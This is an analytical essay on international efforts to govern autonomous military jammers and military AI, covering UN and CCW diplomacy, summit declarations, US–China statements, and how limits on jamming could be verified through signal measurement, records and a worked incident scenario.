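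Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the CCW's existing rules. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

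Activists blamed the military powers for the result, and the Associated Press reports that they complained of obstruction, largely by Russia, during the week. The two-year mandate is closer to what the United States had requested in September than to what the seven states proposed. This does not prove that American diplomats forced it through, because India and others had also asked for more time, and France had said it would accept a compromise.

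The mandate apparently lets the group revise the definition, since the December draft allowed for later changes, including the exclusion of certain types of system. A delegation could propose language on non-kinetic force to get jammers covered, or ask for an explicit exemption for them like the Pentagon's.

### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so it can adopt texts that the CCW could not, but its resolutions on weapons do not bind states. According to the ICRC's statement in A News, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in October 2026 in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The full Assembly normally votes on such resolutions in December.

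The 163 votes cannot be compared directly with the 76 states that had backed negotiations by early September, because a vote for a resolution commits a government to little and the word "instrument" leaves room for a non-binding text. The 76 states had said they were ready to move towards a legally binding one.

The Assembly discusses other military uses of AI separately. In December 2024 it adopted Resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on subjects other than lethal autonomous weapons. Surveillance and decision-support software fit into these separate talks.

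A jammer that acts on its own could be left out of both the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the wider talks on military AI. Delegates in Geneva may consider it not lethal enough, while those in the wider talks may leave it to Geneva because it is an autonomous weapon.

Resolution 80/58, from 2025, continued these wider talks and led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. The exchanges let governments, companies and researchers compare views, but any rules would have to come from a later process. The format is somewhat useful for electronic warfare, because a government can explain how it supervises a jammer without first agreeing whether the jammer is a weapon.

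In 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it. Nearly a third of the 171 votes were negative or abstentions, compared with about 4% for resolution 79/239. Support seems to be lower when a resolution addresses systems that particular governments operate and keep secret than when it sets out general principles.

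### The summits and the political declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action there. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, though China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final text, according to Reuters, and the United States and China were not among them.

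The loss of both leading military AI powers matters more than the total number of endorsements, which is an imperfect measure of interest because the texts became more detailed and a government can endorse one later. The summits were meant to be easier than the CCW, since they ask for no binding commitment and no single government can veto a text.

The Seoul blueprint calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. This wording is unusually broad. "Informing" could include the analysis of warning data, which a promise about only the final decision would leave out. But the wording covers only a state's own nuclear decisions, not its jamming of another country's warning radars.

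The United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the summit in The Hague. An early version included nearly the same sentence on nuclear weapons, but the revised text of November 2023 omitted it. By late 2024, the date of the last widely cited count, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. Russia and China were not among them.

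The declaration's measures apply to military AI in general, so they cover an autonomous jammer whether or not it counts as a weapon. They include oversight by senior officials for uses with serious consequences, realistic testing, and a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Using an autonomous jammer near a nuclear warning radar would seem to be a use with serious consequences. An American official who followed the declaration would therefore want senior oversight of that jammer, although the Pentagon's own directive exempts it from senior review. The declaration gives other governments no right to insist on that oversight.

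The December draft of the CCW elements does not mention electronic warfare or surveillance, the declaration's measures do not single them out, and the summit texts and General Assembly resolutions set no specific rules for them. The texts still apply more easily to surveillance software, because they repeatedly address how people use information from machines. Transmitting a signal that disrupts another country's equipment is a different problem, which diplomats have mostly left to radio law.

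### What American and Chinese leaders have agreed

The most specific US–Chinese statement on military AI covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it. The statement was not a treaty, and it provides no way to check what either side's software does.

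In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to work on military crisis communications. These steps are more practical, because a commander who learns that a jammer has misfired needs someone to call. The incident channel would be hard to use for electronic warfare if callers first had to show that AI was involved. A jammed radar's crew can measure the interference but cannot tell from the signal whether a person, a fixed table or a learning program started it. On a military crisis line, an officer can report the interference and ask for it to stop without knowing the cause.

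Such a line works only if someone answers it and has the authority to order the jammer turned off. Chinese forces have sometimes failed to answer American calls during disputes, and China suspended several military contacts in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Because either government can close the line in protest, it is least dependable in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

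President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. American officials said the two leaders had reached an understanding on AI, but no written statement recorded it. Leaders may honour a spoken understanding, and leaving it unwritten can let them agree to more than their bureaucracies would accept on paper. But an officer planning a patrol cannot look it up, and the two governments may remember its terms differently. If a jammer blinded a Chinese coastal radar the following month, neither government could cite wording that the other had accepted.

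## Proposed restraints and how they could be checked

A treaty that required a person to approve every jamming transmission would be very hard to check, because the same jammer can run with or without approval and the difference may be one software setting. According to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, other states cannot readily verify whether an uncrewed system is under remote control or acting autonomously. An inspector who read the code would learn only what was installed at the time, and the owner could load another version afterward.

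In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how nuclear inspectors distinguished the Soviet SS-20 missile, banned under a 1987 treaty, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent measurement for AI, because attempts to explain a neural network from its inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

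### What a transmission gives away

A jammer has to transmit, and other states can detect the transmission, measure it and often locate its source. Rules about the signal are therefore easier to check than rules about the jammer's software. Armed forces already have much of the equipment needed for these checks. The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* reports that Russia and China each field several mobile systems that can find the direction of a radio source.

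Satellites can search much larger areas. A satellite moving towards a transmitter receives a slightly higher frequency than the transmitter sends, and a lower one as it moves away:

frequency shift = closing speed ÷ wavelength

The main GPS signal has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres, so each 100 metres per second of closing speed raises the received frequency by about 525 hertz. This shift passes through zero when the satellite is nearest the transmitter, and it changes faster if the transmitter lies close to the satellite's track. One pass can therefore be enough to estimate the transmitter's position.

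Spoofers are harder to locate because they give each counterfeit satellite signal its own changing frequency. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (Clements, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for locating them despite this. The satellite's motion shifts all the false signals together, and a navigation receiver registers that common shift as an error in its own clock. The record of the apparent clock error therefore contains the closing speed between the satellite and the spoofer. The researchers tested the method on spoofing signals from a known ground station, sent on a frequency that navigation satellites do not use. They had earlier used two satellites to locate more than 30 interference sources across the Near East from a single recording.

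The single-satellite method assumes a stationary transmitter with a fairly steady frequency. A jammer can evade it by varying its frequency, sending a narrow beam that misses the satellite or flying on an aircraft. Pojani, Tegedor and colleagues (2026) also assume a stationary source in *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers*. They located test jammers in Norway using heavily compressed recordings from one small research satellite. When they removed the strongest jammer's signal from the data, weaker emissions from distant regions became visible, so a strong jammer does not necessarily hide the others.

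Even good technology does not guarantee that the source of GNSS interference will be found. RNT Foundation's *Find GNSS Interference w/in 100m from Low Earth Orbit* describes a two-satellite method that locates a source within an ellipse of 619 by 77 metres, but it also describes an incident near Dallas in which GPS failed for 24 hours and nobody ever found the source. A satellite has to be overhead and monitoring the area, and someone with authority has to act on the result.

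### Limits on place, power, frequency and duration

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (CNAS, 2021) suggest that states could declare some areas, such as a demilitarised zone or the path of airliners, off limits to autonomous systems. Another state could check compliance by locating transmitters. But a jammer just outside the zone can disrupt receivers inside it, so for electronic warfare the limit should cover signals reaching into the zone as well as aircraft. States would find such limits hard to accept in disputed areas, where armed forces most want to jam and staying out may look like giving up a territorial claim.

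Limits on power are carried over from civilian radio regulation. In free space, the power S that crosses each square metre at distance R from a transmitter is:

S = P × G ÷ (4πR²)

If a ship 100 kilometres away measures 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per square metre, the transmitter's power (P) multiplied by its antenna's gain towards the ship (G) is about 100 watts. That measurement cannot distinguish a 100-watt transmitter radiating equally in all directions from a 1-watt transmitter with a gain of 100 pointed at the ship. A cap on transmitter power would therefore cause disputes that such measurements could not settle. A cap on the signal's strength at an agreed line would be simpler to check, because the state on the other side can measure it directly. The military drawback, according to the jamming equation, is that a jammer with a hundredth of the power can overcome the same radio link from only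 a tenth of the distance.

Frequency limits are even easier to check, because a receiver tuned to the forbidden band shows whether it is being jammed. But an opponent could exploit the limits by moving its drones' control links into that band.

A limit on duration would act like the five-second halt that helped end the 2010 stock-market crash. In the feedback model with k = 1.2, a two-second limit would stop the exchange at about twice its initial intensity. Both jammers would then have to stay silent long enough for an officer to review what had happened. One side could get around the rule by alternating between two jammers, though direction-finding might expose this. A pause could also be fatal to an aircraft with a missile approaching, so the rule would need an exception for aircraft under attack. But a jammer that misidentified an ordinary radar as a missile's guidance radar would then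 keep transmitting when it should pause.

The closest existing proposal to a restraint on electronic warfare is in CNAS's 2024 report, which recommends that the United States and China avoid blinding each other's uncrewed craft, including their navigation and collision-avoidance sensors and their control and communication systems. A drone's owner would notice a lost link, but would need independent measurements to rule out a fault. Each side would give up one of its main defences against drones, which may be why either could suspend the measure at any time under the proposal.

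### Lists of signals never to be jammed

The international agencies for telecommunications, aviation and shipping have already asked states to protect satellite navigation. Distress frequencies would be the easiest to add, because they are few and public.

Medical signals are harder because, as Simonen (2026) points out in *Targeting a Satellite*, hospitals do not emit a special kind of radio wave or necessarily use a special frequency, so a jammer cannot recognise them by listening. Somebody would have to register them. Simonen suggests that the International Telecommunication Union give the Red Cross technical advice on how humanitarian law applies to electronic warfare, and that experts write a manual like those for cyber and space operations. The same institutions could maintain a no-jam list, though neither proposal calls for one. Armies might hide their own traffic on protected channels,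 so the list would need a procedure for challenging entries.

To follow Acton's advice, an autonomous jammer would need a list of nuclear-warning links, but that list would show an enemy which links to attack. A state could disguise the important links by listing 100 when only five matter to its nuclear forces, but its opponent would then have to spare 95 ordinary links as well. Protecting whole areas around warning radars would reveal less, since everyone knows where the large ones are. Neither method would stop a deliberate attack.

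### Shut-off, human renewal and records

Proposals for automatic shut-off come from general rules on weapons and military AI. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) highlights the Pentagon's time limit on engagements by autonomous weapons. A similar limit on a jammer could end automatic mode after 30 minutes unless an officer renews it.

An outsider can detect that a jammer has stopped transmitting, but cannot see how its use is renewed. The owner might program the software to renew automatically, or the officer might press the button without looking at the screen. A compulsory one-minute pause in jamming before each renewal would be detectable, but an enemy could time an attack for that minute.

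In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) propose a continuous archive of what a military AI system did, how it reached its decisions and what its operators told it. For a jammer, the archive would need to include the signals the jammer received, its software version and every transmission it made. The archive could help explain an incident after it happened but would not prevent it.

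The obvious way to cheat is to edit the archive afterwards. Cryptographic hashes offer a partial safeguard. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A navy could give its rival a hash for each minute of the archive without revealing the contents. After an incident, it could disclose only the disputed minute, and the rival could check that the hash still matched. This would expose a later edit but would not prove that the original entry was true. If the rival had recorded a transmission that the archive lacked, it would know that something was missing. Navies would probably resist disclosure, because even one minute might reveal how the jammer classifies radars.

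### Test standards

CNAS's 2021 paper also proposes common international standards for testing military AI, but accepts that nobody could enforce or verify them. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) argues that existing international standards bodies could help governments agree on whether systems behave appropriately. A standard for jammers might require testing them against unfamiliar radars and near civilian receivers.

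A state could publish its test procedures without the results, which would reveal little about its equipment. It could also pass the tests with one version of the software and deploy another. CNAS warns that better testing would help a rival build more effective weapons. That risk seems worth accepting for a jammer whose main danger to both sides is a false alarm. The Strategist's article on Australian policy recommends testing for national accountability, but that testing would give a rival no evidence.

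### Advance notice

Advance notice of exercises, a Cold War measure, would be easy to apply to jamming. A navy would announce when and where it planned to jam, and its rival could compare the announcement with the signals its receivers picked up. The rival could also send a ship to record the signals.

Notice makes unannounced jamming more alarming. In the earlier example, where jamming raised the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to about 15%, A jammed the radars on 5% of peaceful days. Suppose A now announces four-fifths of that jamming, so unannounced jamming occurs on only 1% of peaceful days. If A would never announce jamming before an attack, unannounced jamming now implies:

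(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

If a state forgot to announce a jamming exercise, the jamming could cause more fear than it would have without a notice system. Announced jamming would not be fully reassuring either, because an attacker could describe its preparations as an exercise.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The broadest proposal in CNAS's 2021 paper is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, it would set rules for encounters between autonomous craft. It could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultations between armed forces and a hotline. The paper's central argument is that other states can observe how a machine behaves even if they cannot see its code.

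Older agreements do not always cover uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. According to CNAS (2024), this would have violated the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

The paper suggests a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous craft fire only if fired upon, so no machine would fire first if everyone complied. A "jam-second" rule would apply the same idea to electronic warfare, but a jammer could still start an exchange by mistaking a harmless signal for jamming. The paper also suggests marking autonomous craft with lights or radio broadcasts. The markings would be reliable only if owners had a reason to be truthful, and many craft can switch in and out of autonomous mode.

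Little work has been done on the idea. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop that followed a $100,000 grant to study it. One participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before it.

### An accusation in a disputed strait

Suppose navies A and B want to limit autonomous jamming near a disputed strait. Their limits cover all jamming there, because if they covered only autonomous jamming, a navy accused of a breach could reply that a sailor had started it. The only exception is defence against a missile in flight.

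| Agreed rule | Can the other navy check it from outside? |
|---|---|
| No transmission longer than 10 seconds, followed by 30 seconds of silence | Yes, with a receiver and a clock |
| Signal below an agreed strength at the other's coast | Yes, at the coast |
| No jamming of distress or satellite-navigation frequencies | Yes, if a receiver is in range |
| An officer renews automatic mode every 30 minutes | No |
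| Each navy keeps records and answers questions within an hour | Only whether an answer arrives |

Suppose noise blinds B's coastal radar for 40 seconds. B's operators first have to rule out a fault in the radar. A separate monitoring receiver recorded the same noise, so the radar is probably working. The signal at the coast was weaker than the agreed limit, but it lasted four times as long as the rules allow.

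B then tries to find out who sent the signal. Two direction-finding stations, each 80 kilometres from the source, measure bearings that cross at a right angle. If each bearing could be wrong by up to 1 degree, the source lies within about 1.4 kilometres of each line, in a square roughly 2.8 kilometres across. The square contains a patrol aircraft from A and a fishing boat. No satellite was overhead to help locate the source, and the aircraft's movement would have complicated the calculation anyway. The aircraft is the more likely source, but B cannot yet rule out a third country's jammer on the boat.

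B calls A with the time, frequency and position of the jamming, and does not need to claim that AI was involved. A stops automatic jamming in the area and checks its archive, which shows that the aircraft's software misclassified a new radar waveform as missile guidance and applied the exception. A discloses its record of the relevant minute, and the code matches the one A had sent. B's own recording confirms that its radar changed waveform just before the jamming began.

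In the strait, B can compare A's explanation with evidence that B collected itself, which makes the explanation more convincing than a bare assurance would have been. When an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, hurting no one, India called it an accident, but Wallin and Reddie note that people still feared a Pakistani response in kind.

This was a breach even if A did not intend it. A could reasonably respond by withdrawing that software and keeping its jammers in the strait under manual control for a month. B cannot inspect the new version, but it can count how often long transmissions recur.

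If A refuses to answer, nobody can force it to. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity. B could respond by suspending the limit on duration for a fixed period and leaving the other rules in place. Jamming A's ships that night would be a poor response while B was still unsure of the source. CNAS's 2024 report warns that in a crisis, a government may use a violation to justify its own escalation, so an agreement can leave both sides worse off than having no agreement.

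### A ban, a code or unilateral restraint

The best argument for a binding ban is clarity. A government that outlaws autonomous jamming can tell its engineers not to build it, and commanders cannot set the rule aside when it is inconvenient. Bans have worked before, as with blinding lasers, which armies could give up with little military disadvantage. CNAS's 2021 paper describes a less successful case. Early twentieth-century rules required submarines to follow the same procedures as surface ships, but surfacing exposed them to attack, so navies abandoned the rules in war. A ban on autonomous jamming would come under similar pressure because aircrews would have to wait for approval while a missile approached.

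A general ban would also be the hardest to verify, because software can hide a violation. UNIDIR (2023) considers a blanket ban on AI technologies unrealistic. A narrower ban is more plausible. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support in Geneva for a two-tier approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Applied to jammers, this approach might prohibit those that deliberately target nuclear-warning systems in peacetime, whether or not a person approves the transmission.

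A limited code of conduct can concentrate on what each side can measure for itself, so it needs no inspectors. That may matter to China, which, according to CNAS's 2024 report, tends to see verification as favouring the stronger party and to want trust before inspections. Such codes can help even if they are imperfect. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea reduced collisions and near-collisions, although Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly border clashes in 2020, but they probably helped limit the soldiers to fists and clubs.

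A code may fail when governments need it most. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises, confidence-building measures appeared unlikely to work in a full-blown crisis. A code for jammers would therefore be most useful earlier, when it could stop a routine incident from starting a crisis.

CNAS's 2024 report recommends unilateral restraint, which does not need a rival's consent, as the first step, with a publicly stated right to suspend it. A navy that shortens its automatic transmissions reduces its own risk of jamming airliners or starting a fight by mistake, so it benefits even if no one else does the same. But its rival may exploit the restraint, as in the delegation game, or not believe that the navy is practicing it.

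A navy can limit that risk by first adopting rules that require it to give up little and that others can observe, such as leaving distress frequencies clear. If its rival monitors those frequencies for a year and finds them clear, the two have a better basis for a code of conduct than a promise about software. A commitment to keep a person in charge of every transmission would require much more trust.
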